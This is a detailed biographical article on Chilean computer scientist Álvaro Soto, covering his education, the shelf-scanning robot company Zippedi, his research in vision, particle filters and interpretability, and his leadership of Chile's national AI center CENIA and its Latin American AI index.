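# Álvaro Soto: Chilean computer scientist and director of the National Center for Artificial Intelligence

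## Education, professorship and the Zippedi robot company

Álvaro Marcelo Soto Arriaza is a Chilean computer scientist who works on machine learning, computer vision and robotics. He is an associate professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC) in Santiago, and since 2021 he has directed the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA), Chile's national AI research center. He also co-founded Zippedi, a company whose robots photograph store shelves to find missing, misplaced or mispriced goods. He is a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Silva (2026), in *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA y fundador de Zippedi* for the Chilean business daily Diario Financiero, wrote that Soto had spent over two decades on a technology the rest of the world discovered three years earlier.

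Machine learning means building programs that improve at a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. Computer vision is the part of AI that gets information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows and where. Soto counts himself in the "machine learning school" and says his main interest is cognition, by which he means how a machine can acquire knowledge through experience and thought. He puts "intelligent" in quotation marks when he applies it to machines, and writes that the ones around us are still very foolish.

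### Education and the PUC post

According to *Alvaro Marcelo Soto Arriaza*, his entry in the public register of researchers kept by ANID, Chile's national research funding agency, Soto earned a professional degree in industrial engineering at PUC in 1993, with an electrical specialization. In 1994 he began working part-time as a research engineer at Dictuc, PUC's engineering services company. He earned a master's degree from Louisiana State University in 1996 and, in 2002, a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University, where he held a graduate fellowship from the Robotics Institute. He joined the PUC faculty full-time that year and has remained there.

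PUC's own faculty page, UC Engineering's *Álvaro Soto*, lists the same three universities without dates, and lists the doctorate twice under different names (Chileans often shorten PUC to UC). ANID adds a 1992 bachelor's in engineering sciences from the Universidad de Chile. Chilean engineering students normally receive that bachelor's on the way to the professional degree, from the same school. Earning the bachelor's at the Universidad de Chile and the professional degree at PUC a year later would be unusual, though not impossible. Selecting the wrong university on an online form would explain the entry just as well.

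The subject of Soto's master's degree is unclear. ANID lists it as computer science, but his tuition award at Louisiana State came from the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and UC Engineering lists only a "Master of Science" with no subject. Both entries may be right, since the two fields overlap and departments sometimes fund each other's students. The ANID entry also places the Louisiana award in Chile, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on any single detail in it.

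TICAL's *Álvaro Soto* (2025), a biography written for a meeting of Latin American research networks, lists undated research stays at the AI laboratories of Stanford and MIT. The ANID register lists neither stay, but it also omits his directorship of CENIA, so the omission is weak evidence that the stays did not happen.

### Grima and IALab

Soto's first research group at PUC was Grima, a machine intelligence and robotics group in the computer science department. *Indoor Mobile Robotics at Grima, PUC* (Caro, Correa et al., 2012) dates the group's work on indoor robots to 2002, the year he arrived. The group built software for wheeled robots that had to find their way around a building, recognize scenes from cameras and range sensors, and behave sensibly around people. Its approach was probabilistic, meaning the programs worked with degrees of confidence that new data could raise or lower.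 By 2012 Grima had more than 25 people, counting full-time professors, visiting researchers and graduate students. Soto is the last of the paper's twelve authors, a position that often goes to the head of a group.

He now leads the Artificial Intelligence Lab, or IALab. *Alvaro Soto*, a short biography from the Latin American AI organization Khipu, puts its membership at more than 50, and his ANID entry gives the same number for "professors, postdoc, and graduate students". Both undated figures probably come from Soto himself, so they amount to one rough estimate. IALab looks like Grima under a broader name and at twice the size, since it is in the same department and draws on the same kinds of people. But Khipu does not mention Grima, and the ANID entry includes the name only in the title of the 2012 paper, so PUC may have renamed the group or Soto may have set up a new one alongside it.

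In the ANID entry, he says the group's policy is to develop machine learning methods in close contact with the fields that use them, such as bioinformatics, astronomy and food quality. He names Zippedi as the group's main spin-off.

### Zippedi

Soto had worked on technology for shops before Zippedi. His ANID entry lists a project that used several video cameras to measure how customers move through large retail stores, and another that used computer vision to supervise and allocate cash registers in grocery stores. It also lists many projects on mobile robots that find their way indoors. Zippedi's robots, which drive through supermarkets and read the shelves, combine both lines of work.

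The robot came out of a three-year study at PUC. Soto led the scientists and graduate students who carried it out, according to *Zippedi* by UC Tech Transfer, the university office that licenses inventions. The funding came from Corfo (the state development agency), Conicyt (the research agency that ANID later replaced) and several Chilean retail chains.

Luis Vera, one of Soto's two co-founders, had approached the same problem from the business side. He had spent years and a good deal of investors' money on it at earlier companies, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Chilean Robot-As-a-Service Company Zippedi Raises $6.9 Million to Digitize Stores* (2022). He had tried fixed cameras, but a store needed far too many of them, and turning the images into usable data was too cumbersome.

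A retailer's database can be wrong about what is on the shelf. It may show twelve cans of paint in stock when the shelf is empty because someone stole them, miscounted them or put them in the wrong aisle. Retailers call this phantom inventory. Watching the sales figures is a cheaper remedy than a robot, since an item that normally sells every few minutes has probably run out if it stops selling. Ariel Schilkrut, the third founder, told Atkins (2019), in *Zippedi launches AI-powered robot to streamline inventory management in Chile*, that this works only for products with very high turnover. For most products, he argued, the alarm comes too late and is too often false. That is plausible for an item that sells once a week, since six days without a sale would be normal and a person or robot would have to check the shelf.

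According to UC Tech Transfer, the robot builds a visual map of a store on its first visit. It uses the map to plan a path through the aisles and finds a new route if it meets an obstacle. Its cameras record the shelves, and software checks the images for missing products, products in the wrong section, and price labels that are missing or do not match the store's database. Staff receive a list of things to fix, and the robot drives back to its base to charge. It does much of this work at night. UC Engineering's *Chilean develop the first robot with artificial intelligence to work in supermarkets* put the workload at over ten thousand products a night; Soto later gave a figure of about twenty thousand.

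People restock the shelves. Atkins describes the robot as fetching goods from the warehouse and carrying them to the shelf, but no other account matches this, and in March 2026 the company was still only exploring robots that could handle objects.

Most accounts say Soto, Vera and Schilkrut founded the company in 2017. Bloomberg Línea adds that the first robot went into service in April 2018. Zippedi gives its founding year as 2018 on its "About" page but as 2017 in a news post from November 2025. The later year may refer to when the first robot went into service.

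Sources differ on who ran Zippedi. ANID's register lists it as a company that Soto co-founded and led. UC Department of Computer Science's *Robot developed by students and DCC teacher wins first place* gives nearly the reverse account, describing Vera and Schilkrut as the developers and Soto as their supervisor. The company's leadership page lists Vera as chief executive, Schilkrut as executive director and Soto as chief research officer, but a company post of March 2026 calls Schilkrut the CEO, perhaps because the Spanish *director ejecutivo* can mean either job. Atkins's statement that Soto "originally led the project" fits the evidence best. He led the university research that produced the robot, and his partners have run the business.

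The register's word "led" comes from a note on the company's best-known prize. In 2018 Zippedi won the digital services category of the Avonni awards, Chile's national innovation prize. A private foundation organizes the awards with the Ministry of Economy, the newspaper El Mercurio and the broadcaster TVN. The telecommunications company Entel sponsored the category, and its release, *XII version of the National Innovation Award*, quotes Soto as hoping that the award would inspire others, because Chileans sometimes do not believe they can develop advanced technology. Biographies such as TICAL's count the Avonni among Soto's own honors, although it was awarded to the company.

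UC Tech Transfer's *Universidad Católica is recognized at the 2020 Technology Transfer Awards* reported that Zippedi had also won first place among university spin-offs and had about 100 robots in Chile, Colombia and the United States. In May 2022, PUC gave Soto an award for an outstanding spin-off. Cenia's *Chilean startup Zippedi is recognized with outstanding spin-off entrepreneurship award* (2022) described the company as one of those that collaborate with the center, so Soto was both director of the center and a partner in a company it worked with.

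In March 2022, Zippedi closed a $6.9 million seed round led by Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investor in robot services. Chilean funds and families from Chile and Colombia also invested. Bloomberg Línea reported that the company had 70 full-time employees, served more than 90 stores and was headquartered in California. Stores pay a set-up fee and then a subscription for the robots instead of buying them outright. Vera said that Chile had been the ideal test market, and that the company had started there with the home improvement chain Sodimac before moving to the same sector in the United States and then to groceries. According to Zippedi, a later round valued the company at $100 million.

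In a 2023 article that Zippedi republished, Soto said that people had told the founders no many times, and that their persistence had taken the robot to Colombia and the United States.

Almost all the information about the company since then comes from Zippedi itself. Zippedi (2026) reports that its robots work in every Sodimac store in Chile, where staff call the machine "Tito", and that a wider rollout in Colombia began in November 2024. It also reports 12% fewer out-of-stock items and half as many errors in displayed prices in a Japanese pilot with Google and the home improvement chain CAINZ. The announcement doesn't include the number of stores or a comparison with stores without robots, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement the robot caused.

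Zippedi then expanded into Europe. In February 2026 one of its robots started work at a Hornbach home improvement store in Zwolle, in the Netherlands, after six months of trials there. Hornbach planned to put one in a German store the following month. The companies say that the camera does not capture recognizable images of people and that the images are deleted after 14 days. By early March Zippedi had robots in stores in the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark, and nearly 200 worldwide. It put its value at about $100 million, roughly the same as after the earlier round, and expected to at least triple in size within the year.

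Zippedi also said its robots had covered around 14 million kilometers, which seems high. That would be 70,000 kilometers for each of 200 robots. A robot moving at a walking pace of five kilometers an hour for eight hours every night would need almost five years to cover that distance, and the fleet was only half as large at the time of the 2020 awards.

A Hornbach customer who photographed the robot in Zwolle wrote online that stores would soon need no staff at all. Hornbach replied that the robot would replace nobody and would free employees to help customers. Soto made a similar argument in 2022, saying the important thing is that the robot helps workers reach their goals faster. Zippedi, however, advertises to retailers that the robot can save up to 350 hours of labor per store per month, roughly the working time of two full-time employees. A store could use those hours to help customers,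 as Hornbach promises, or it could employ fewer people.

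## Research from robot vision to language models

Soto's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon was about combining visual cues such as color, depth, motion and shape, with most weight given to whichever was most reliable at the moment. A robot that works among people can rarely depend on one cue. It can follow someone in a red jacket by color, for example, until the light changes or another person in a red jacket walks past. The other cues fail in other situations.

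### The 2002 thesis

Soto's page on Academic Tree, a user-edited record of who trained whom, lists the roboticist Pradeep Khosla as his doctoral mentor, and their joint papers are consistent with this. Khosla headed CyberScout, a project that Carnegie Mellon launched in 1997 to build semi-autonomous all-terrain vehicles for military and security surveillance. Soto is not on the project's staff list, but he was first author of *CyberATVs* (1999), a paper with Khosla and three others on using such vehicles for reconnaissance.

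In Soto's 2002 thesis, *A Probabilistic Approach for the Adaptive Integration of Multiple Visual Cues*, each vision algorithm is a separate program that he calls an "agent". Each agent uses a single property (color, depth, motion or shape) to estimate where the target may be, and a particle filter combines the estimates.

A particle filter keeps many guesses about the target's position at once, each with a weight that expresses how plausible it is. When a new video frame arrives, the filter first moves the guesses to where the target may have gone since the last one. It then compares each guess with the image and updates its weight:

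new weight ∝ old weight × likelihood of what the camera saw, if the target were at that position

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, the filter divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. Most versions then draw a new set of guesses, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights, and the cycle starts again.

In an example with invented numbers, three guesses start with equal weights. The color program gives them likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the shape program gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The products are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum, 0.43, gives new weights of about 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Because both programs give the first guess the highest likelihood, the filter assigns it more weight than the 0.60 it would get from color alone.

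That extra confidence is justified only if the cues are independent given the target's position, meaning that an error in one cue doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. If a shadow causes the same error in both programs, multiplying their likelihoods counts that error twice.

Soto made the filter adapt both the number of guesses and the rule for moving them between frames. A few guesses are enough when the target is in plain view, but many more are needed after the filter has lost it. Fox's *KLD-Sampling* had already proposed a way to reduce the number when the probability is concentrated in a small area. The rule for moving the guesses matters when a person turns suddenly. A filter designed for steady walking will then put nearly all its guesses in the wrong place, and reweighting cannot help if none of them is near the target. Soto and Khosla's *Adaptive Agent Based System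 for State Estimation Using Dynamic Multidimensional Information Sources* (2003) also made the agents adaptive, giving each one a function for evaluating its own performance so that the system could choose among them while running.

In his thesis proposal, *Adaptive Agent Based System for Knowledge Discovery in Visual Information* (2000), Soto planned to test the system on two problems, following a moving target and detecting obstacles. In *Probabilistic Adaptive Agent Based System for Dynamic State Estimation* (2001), Soto and Khosla called the results of an early human-tracking test encouraging. For the thesis, Soto tested target tracking in simulations and on a mobile platform, and judged that the system compared well with the best trackers of the time. He published the improved filter separately in *Self Adaptive Particle Filter* (2005), where he tested it on a synthetic example and a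 real video sequence and reported that it needed about as much computation as the standard version.

### Robots, stars and genes

Back in Chile, Soto applied the probabilistic approach to robots that move around buildings. Such a robot has to map its surroundings and work out its own position at the same time, because each task depends on the other. *A statistical approach to simultaneous mapping and localization for mobile robots* (2007), which Soto wrote with the statisticians Araneda and Fienberg, tre ​ats this as a statistical problem. He then worked with Pablo Espinace and others on recognizing a room from the objects in it, much as a person might identify an office from a desk and a screen. With Iván Lillo and Juan Carlos Niebles, he broke complex human activities in video down into body poses and short actions.

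Soto's work on anomaly detection, the search for records that do not fit the rest of a dataset, took him outside robotics. In 2004, he and two colleagues published a paper on finding rare objects in very large astronomical datasets. With Tomás Puelma and the molecular geneticist Rodrigo Gutiérrez, he used patterns of gene activity to predict what individual genes do, and in 2017 the three were part of a larger team that published a web server for such predictions. His other papers cover grading corn tortillas by camera, finding fish bones in X-ray images and predicting which industrial wine fermentations will go wrong.

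Soto's work on language grew out of his work on robots. *Translating Navigation Instructions in Natural Language to a High-Level Plan for Behavioral Robot Navigation* (Zang, Pokle and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to turn free-form directions into a plan a robot could follow. The team, with Soto as sixth of seven authors, tested it on a new dataset of 10,050 pairs of instructions and plans. The network learned the whole translation from examples, a change from his thesis, which combined separate vision algorithms with explicit rules of probability.

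In the following years, Soto also studied language in its own right. In 2022, Vladimir Araujo, Soto and others built tests for Spanish language models, which had few systematic evaluations at the time. Another group led by Araujo studied how a model can learn tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. A common method is to store some old examples and train on them again. The group found that storing a random selection worked well, so elaborate ways of choosing examples may not be worth the effort. Soto also worked with Pablo Messina and others on extracting factual statements from radiology reports.

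He was rarely the first author of these papers. *Soto, Alvaro*, his page in the machine-learning catalogue ML Anthology, lists 19 of his papers from 2005 to 2025. He wrote the 2005 paper on particle filters alone and is listed last on 11 of the other 18, which fits his role as head of a research group. The first author is usually whoever did most of the work, often a student, though the order does not show who had the idea.

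### Stopping when the answer is settled

In the late 2010s, most neural networks for vision used the same amount of computation on every input. A question about the shape of the only red object in a picture took as many steps as one that linked four objects by their positions. In *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning* (2020), Soto and first author Cristóbal Eyzaguirre introduced DACT, a method that lets a network stop early.

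They added DACT to MAC, an existing network that answers questions about images in a fixed number of steps, usually 12. At each step, MAC selects part of the question, then part of the image, and updates its memory. With DACT, each step also produces a provisional answer and a number between 0 and 1 for its uncertainty. The product of all the uncertainties so far is *p*. The network keeps a running average of the answers, giving weight *p* to the next step's answer and 1 − *p* to the previous average. Because *p* never rises, the steps after one with low uncertainty have little effect on the average. During training, a penalty on high values of *p* encourages the network to reach its final answer in fewer steps.

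In use, the network stops once the remaining steps cannot change its answer. Suppose the leading answer has probability *A*, the runner-up has *B*, and *d* steps remain. In the worst case every remaining step would give the leader nothing and the runner-up full support. The network can therefore stop when

*A*(1 − *p*)^*d* ≥ *B* + *pd*

With *A* = 0.9, *B* = 0.05 and four steps remaining (these numbers are also invented), if *p* is 0.05, the left side is about 0.73 and the right side is 0.25, so the network stops. If *p* is 0.2, the left side falls to about 0.37 and the right side rises to 0.85, so it must continue.

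The main test was CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects with questions about them. DACT used more steps on harder types of question without being told which ones were hard. With up to 15 steps allowed, it answered 98.72% correctly. Eyzaguirre and Soto's own unmodified copy of MAC had reached 98.6%, and they cite 98.9% for the original. Their conclusion that DACT improved on the previous best results for CLEVR therefore holds only against the versions they trained themselves. DACT had a clearer advantage over an older stopping method, Adaptive Computation Time. Changing the penalty for extra steps barely affected the older method, and a version without any penalty averaged 3.2 steps and answered 95.8% correctly.

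On GQA, which has more varied images and questions, DACT did not improve accuracy. Its best version scored 77.35% with about three steps on average, while plain MAC scored 77.51% with two. Extra steps hardly helped MAC on this test, so an adaptive method could save little computation.

Eyzaguirre and Soto also argued that DACT made the network easier to interpret, because it took fewer redundant steps and researchers could read its provisional answer at each step. They gave examples but did not measure how well people understood the network. A 2022 follow-up applied DACT to BERT, an early language model, to control how many of its layers run. Today's language models instead mostly vary their computation by writing more or less reasoning before they answer.

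### Why more colors helped with shapes

Systematic generalization is the ability to use familiar parts in new combinations. For example, people who know what a cube is can recognize one in a color they have never seen on a cube, but neural networks often cannot. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing the training data alone could produce this ability in neural networks. Felipe del Río was the first of seven authors and Soto the last.

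Del Río and colleagues generated pictures of three to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders, each with a written description that had some words missing. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had to fill in the missing words. The 75,000 training examples left out certain combinations of color with cubes and cylinders, which appeared only in a separate test. The researchers then varied the number of colors while keeping the training set the same size.

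| Colors in training | Shape accuracy, familiar combinations | Shape accuracy, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

Random guessing among three shapes would score about 33%, so 0.6% means the network was wrong in a consistent way. It had apparently learned to infer the shape from the color. If the training pictures contained red cubes but no red cylinders, it would classify a red cylinder as a cube.

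More examples of the same kind did not help. With eight colors, accuracy on unseen combinations fell from 2.1% with an eighth of the data to 0.6% with all of it. With 216 colors, accuracy reached 81.0% with just a quarter of the data. Two other changes gave smaller gains. At 64 colors, limiting each picture to three colors raised shape accuracy on unseen combinations from 48.5% to 63.3% but lowered color accuracy from 73.0% to 58.7%. Randomly shifting the hues raised shape accuracy to 63.8%. With only eight colors, accuracy stayed low after either change.

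Del Río and colleagues found that shrinking the eight-color network reduced its score to zero, while enlarging the 216-color network raised its score to as much as 93.5%. These results count against one explanation, that 216 colors are too many to memorize in combination with shapes, which forces the network to learn the two separately. If that were the reason, a smaller network should do better, since it has less room for memorizing.

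They found better support for an explanation based on how much an object's color reveals about its shape. The less color revealed about shape in the training data, the better the network did on unseen combinations (a correlation of −0.79). The network's internal representations also became more regular, so that the change from a red cube to a red cylinder pointed in nearly the same direction as the change from a green cube to a green cylinder. This regularity correlated with accuracy (0.73), but that does not prove it caused the improvement. A simpler cause may be that many of the 216 colors are close neighbors, so a cylinder in an unseen shade may look much like one from training.

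Others have since found similar patterns with different networks and data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that even with four times as much training data, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen combinations, while more varied data helped. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) extends the result to image generators. For a fixed number of training pictures, covering more combinations helped more than showing each one more often.

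### Planting a program in a language model

A transformer passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. The list contains whatever the model has computed so far, but in a form that people cannot read directly. In their 2025 paper *Tracr-Injection*, first author Tomás Vergara-Browne and Soto trained a language model to keep readable variables in the residual stream.

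They started from RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform, and Tracr, a tool that turns a RASP program into a working transformer. In a transformer built this way, researchers know what every number stands for. Vergara-Browne and Soto then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with three goals:

- to give correct answers on the task
- to keep a part of its residual stream that a simple linear formula can translate into the residual stream of the Tracr transformer
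- to stay close to the original GPT-2 on ordinary web text

They also swapped the rest of the residual stream between training examples, so the model had to get its answer from the translatable part.

The tasks were counting the letter x, adding numbers of up to three digits, and checking whether every type of bracket in a string balances. GPT-2 could do almost none of this beforehand. After the injection it scored 99.2% on counting, 95.0% on addition and 99.9% on brackets, and its performance on ordinary text hardly changed. Conventional training scored higher, at 99.8%, 99.7% and 100%, but the injection lets a researcher decode the model's intermediate steps, such as how many brackets of each type have opened and closed so far in a string.

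To test whether the model used these counts or only stored them, Vergara-Browne and Soto added random noise to the part of the residual stream that held the bracket variables and, in a separate run, to an equal number of random directions. Noise in the bracket variables did more damage at every strength, so the model relied on them at least in part.

It had not necessarily learned the whole program. They tested it on inputs unlike those in training, including some that the original program would handle perfectly.

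| Test | Program handles it? | Injection | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets: last one missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets: three times as long | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets: a fourth type | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition: repeated carrying (299 + 1) | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition: four digits | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition: decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting: only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
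| Counting: three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting: z in place of y | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |

A model that ran the programs would score near 100% in every row marked "yes", but this one did so only for brackets. The injected model clearly generalized better on brackets, but following the program cannot be the whole reason, because it also succeeded with a fourth type of bracket, for which the program has no rule. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the variables do not hold up on inputs far from the training data. They tested only GPT-2 and ran each experiment with a single random seed.

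The experiment shows that a language model can be trained to contain readable variables and use them. It does not show how GPT-2, or any other model, solves problems when it learns on its own. Its main use would be to test the tools researchers use to study that question. If a tool indicated that a certain group of components does addition, researchers could check the result against the planted program, whereas they usually don't know the right answer.

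Other researchers are building such answer keys from small transformers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of them, with 163 labeled components, to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. These transformers also come from Tracr programs, but they were retrained to look more like ordinary networks. Such retraining is hard to do reliably. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) dropped 21 of 30 candidate programs because the transformers trained on them did not reproduce the programs' behavior.

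### Relevance to AI safety

*Tracr-Injection* is the closest of these papers to AI safety. Safety researchers want to check how a model reaches an answer as well as whether the answer looks right. Vergara-Browne and Soto cite the International AI Safety Report among the calls for more transparent systems. However, their experiments involved brackets and sums, not deception or dangerous abilities, and a tool that finds a planted program might miss something a model has learned on its own.

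The color experiments are relevant to reliability because the eight-color network scored 99.6% on pictures like those in its training data but failed almost completely on new combinations. Anyone who approves an AI system based on test scores risks missing this kind of failure. But del Río and colleagues were studying how networks generalize, and their evidence comes from artificial pictures of three shapes. DACT has an even weaker link to safety. It lets researchers see a network's provisional answers, but it was designed to save computation.

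Soto's work on robot navigation, action recognition and anomaly detection belongs to robotics, computer vision and data analysis. Some of it has obvious social consequences, especially the surveillance vehicles at Carnegie Mellon and a later project on detecting unusual events when monitoring elderly people. This research aimed to make such systems work better rather than to study the harm they could do.

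## Directing CENIA

CENIA opened in November 2021, two months after Chile's government approved its first National AI Policy. Soto has directed the center from the start and was one of the experts the government consulted on AI policy.

### The 2021 policy and the new center

Work on the policy began in 2019, and the science ministry brought in a committee of experts the following year. Radio Antillanca, a Chilean radio station, put their number at 12. Soto was probably one of them. The best evidence is a later ministry release, republished by Mediabanco, which lists him among the ten experts at a meeting where the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, reconvened the people who had advised on the 2021 policy. Etcheverry had also invited some newcomers, and the release doesn't identify them, but CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025), the center's annual report for 2024, also lists Soto among the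 experts who took part in drafting and updating the policy.

The release is undated, but it places the meeting a month after Etcheverry took office in March 2023, so the experts probably met in April, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), the decree approving the updated policy, also dates the committee's review to 2023. The experts discussed automation and jobs, cybersecurity, the blurring of true and false, and whether to regulate AI through general principles or specific laws. The release attributes none of these points to Soto.

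He was one of many contributors to the update. More than 300 people joined discussions around the country, and 640 answered an online consultation. Soto also testified to the Senate on a bill to regulate AI and advised committees at the interior and science ministries.

Etcheverry told the experts that Chile had CENIA thanks to the 2021 policy, but the dates suggest a looser connection. The policy's decree is from September 20, 2021, and CENIA started in November, after a funding competition its founders had entered that year with promises of support from 12 companies. The competition was almost certainly under way before the policy took effect.

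ANID ran the competition, and CENIA is one of its "basal" centers, which receive core funding for several years. The four founding universities are PUC, the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. They asked for about $11.2 million and got $10.1 million, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023). ANID cut the travel budget because of the pandemic, and it also cut extra pay for researchers who already had university salaries. It added money for engineers and other professionals. The peso then fell, so in 2022 the award was worth only about $7.6 million, which was a problem because CENIA had to buy its computers abroad.

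CENIA's first annual report names Soto as director but doesn't describe how he was selected. Applicants for grants of this kind usually name a director in the bid, so the winning proposal probably named him.

### Organization and money

CENIA spent its first months inside PUC, which could offer its staff only temporary contracts. These contracts put off some candidates who already had permanent jobs. Registro Civil's *Certificado de Directorio de Persona Jurídica sin Fines de Lucro* (2026), a certificate from Chile's civil registry, shows that CENIA became a nonprofit corporation in February 2022, with Soto as president of the board for a five-year term. One of the other seven board members was Ariel Schilkrut, his co-founder at Zippedi.

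Zippedi, two of whose founders sat on CENIA's board, was also one of the center's first customers. By mid-2022 the center had signed project contracts with only two companies, Entel and Zippedi. The Zippedi project involved reconstructing a store in 3D and correcting visual errors in the robot's pictures.

Some overlap was natural, since CENIA exists partly to move research into companies and Zippedi came out of Soto's research group. But the 2022 report doesn't give the contract's price or indicate whether the two men stayed out of the decision. Schilkrut may have held the seat that CENIA reserves for industry. The registry's list of board members dates from 2022, so he may have left since.

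Soto and his deputy, Marcela Peña, lead the center's strategy and science, while a manager coordinates daily operations. In 2022 the manager was Rolando Martínez, and Rodrigo Durán ran outreach. Durán has since become general manager, and still held the post in September 2026, when he spoke to Ferraro (2026) about AI in the wrong hands in *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*. In practice the jobs of director and manager overlap, as Durán has also advised ministries and led a Senate working group on talent.

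The research unit covers five areas:

- deep learning for vision and language
- neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic
- AI inspired by the brain
- machine learning that builds in the laws of physics
- human-centered AI, including fairness and transparency

In its third year the center published 94 papers, more than twice its target of 44. Dozens of researchers, most of them employed by universities, wrote these papers. Soto was one of three principal investigators for vision and language in 2022, but the 2024 report lists two other people in that role.

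The technology transfer unit builds AI systems for companies and public bodies. It had 21 company projects in the third year and brought in $644,000. The annual report gives this as 27% of CENIA's total income in one place and 27% of its core funding in another, but these figures can't both be right.

Outreach is harder to measure. CENIA reported an audience of more than 80,000 for the year, but over 60,000 of them were visitors to its stand at Congreso Futuro, a large public science event. Its own 57 events reached 22,360 people. A course for senior managers drew 840 applications, and 172 people completed it. CENIA acknowledged that it had mostly been counting attendance and planned to measure impact better from its fourth year.

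Its newer training program, Hazlo con IA ("Do it with AI"), is much bigger. Radio Infinita's *Gerente General CENIA* (2026) reported 150,000 enrollments in under a year at $12 per person, or about $1.8 million in total. The station described the learning as "really measured", but enrollment figures don't show how many people finished or what they learned.

CENIA had 50 professionals and 84 students in June 2022. By December 2024 it had more than 150 professionals, according to ANID's *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA*, though that figure probably includes university researchers who are not on its payroll. CENIA had difficulty keeping its own full-time researchers. In the third year, one left for the Universidad de Chile, another for the Universidad de Tarapacá and a third for a job abroad, and it struggled to find replacements of the same standard.

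CENIA's *Estados de Resultados Integrales* (2026) give the corporation's income and spending in millions of Chilean pesos:

| Period | Operating income | Other income | Costs and expenses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | +4.1 |
| 2023 | 491.4 | 1,238.0 | 2,214.4 | −485.8 |
| 2024 | 986.5 | 865.6 | 2,915.1 | −1,063.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 627.6 | 1,097.7 | 1,942.6 | −217.3 |

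The 2022 figures are tiny, probably because most of the money still went through PUC. "Other income" probably includes the ANID grant. In 2024 CENIA doubled its operating income, but other income fell by 30% and spending rose by almost a third, which left a loss of about $1.1 million. The center wasn't necessarily short of cash, since a grant can arrive in one year and pay for work in the next. Still, three losses in a row suggest that its contracts and courses do not yet cover the cost of its growth.

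It is unclear whether ANID has renewed the grant. The original plan set goals for five years, which ended in November 2026, and Soto's term as board president runs until February 2027. TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA* still called him the center's director in December 2025. In October 2026 TeleSemana (2026), a telecommunications news site, called him the "founding director". The phrase could equally describe a founder who has left or one who is still in charge, and no successor appears to have been named.

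### ILIA

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA in Spanish) compares how prepared countries are to develop, use and govern AI. CENIA started it with $45,000 from CAF, a regional development bank, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. The first edition, in 2023, covered 12 countries. With support from CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, the 2024 edition covered 19. The fourth edition, published in October 2026, covers 20, including Trinidad and Tobago for the first time.

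The index has three dimensions. "Enabling factors" are what a country needs before it can do much with AI, such as computing power, internet access, data and trained people. "Research, development and adoption" covers scientific work, innovation and the use of AI by companies. "Governance" covers national strategies, institutions and regulation. The 2026 edition also covers whether people can afford paid AI tools and compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore.

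Chile came first with 71.4 points, ahead of Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67. Colombia was fourth with 56.8, and seven countries, including Bolivia and Venezuela, scored below 35. Chile does not lead on every measure, however. TeleSemana reported that Brazil has 87.7% of the region's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that Uruguay's companies are the most likely to use AI. Of the 20 countries, 85% have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have given theirs a budget.

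CENIA, which receives core funding from the Chilean state, helps produce an index that ranks Chile first. The index also takes into account specialized AI research centers such as CENIA. The government's updated AI policy lists CENIA's creation among the measures that put Chile in first place, citing the 2023 index.

CEPAL's involvement is the main safeguard. Its officials coordinate the index with CENIA's staff, and in January 2024 CEPAL hired Centro México Digital, an independent consultancy, to review the method. According to CENIA, the review validated the results and recommended measuring more things. However, CEPAL and CENIA's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025* (2025) lists three people from Centro México Digital among its contributors.

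The findings also provide some evidence against favoritism. The 2023 edition criticized Chile for lacking its own high-performance computers for AI, making little use of its data and producing few patents. The more realistic worry is that a Chilean team would tend to choose indicators on which Chile does well, without meaning to. Only three points separate Chile and Brazil, so different indicators or weights might reverse their order. Independent reviewers could test this by recalculating the ranking with several sets of weights.

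The 2025 edition of the index lists Soto first among its seven coordinators. Four of them, including Durán, are from CENIA, and three are from CEPAL. A much larger group produced the country scores, with contributors and data from across the region.

### Latam-GPT

CENIA also coordinates Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. Its promoters estimate that Spanish makes up about 4% of the training data for large AI models, and Portuguese about 2%. A model trained on little text from the region may be less accurate about its laws, history and ways of speaking. Latam-GPT is meant to cover these subjects better and to give universities, companies and governments a base for their own applications.

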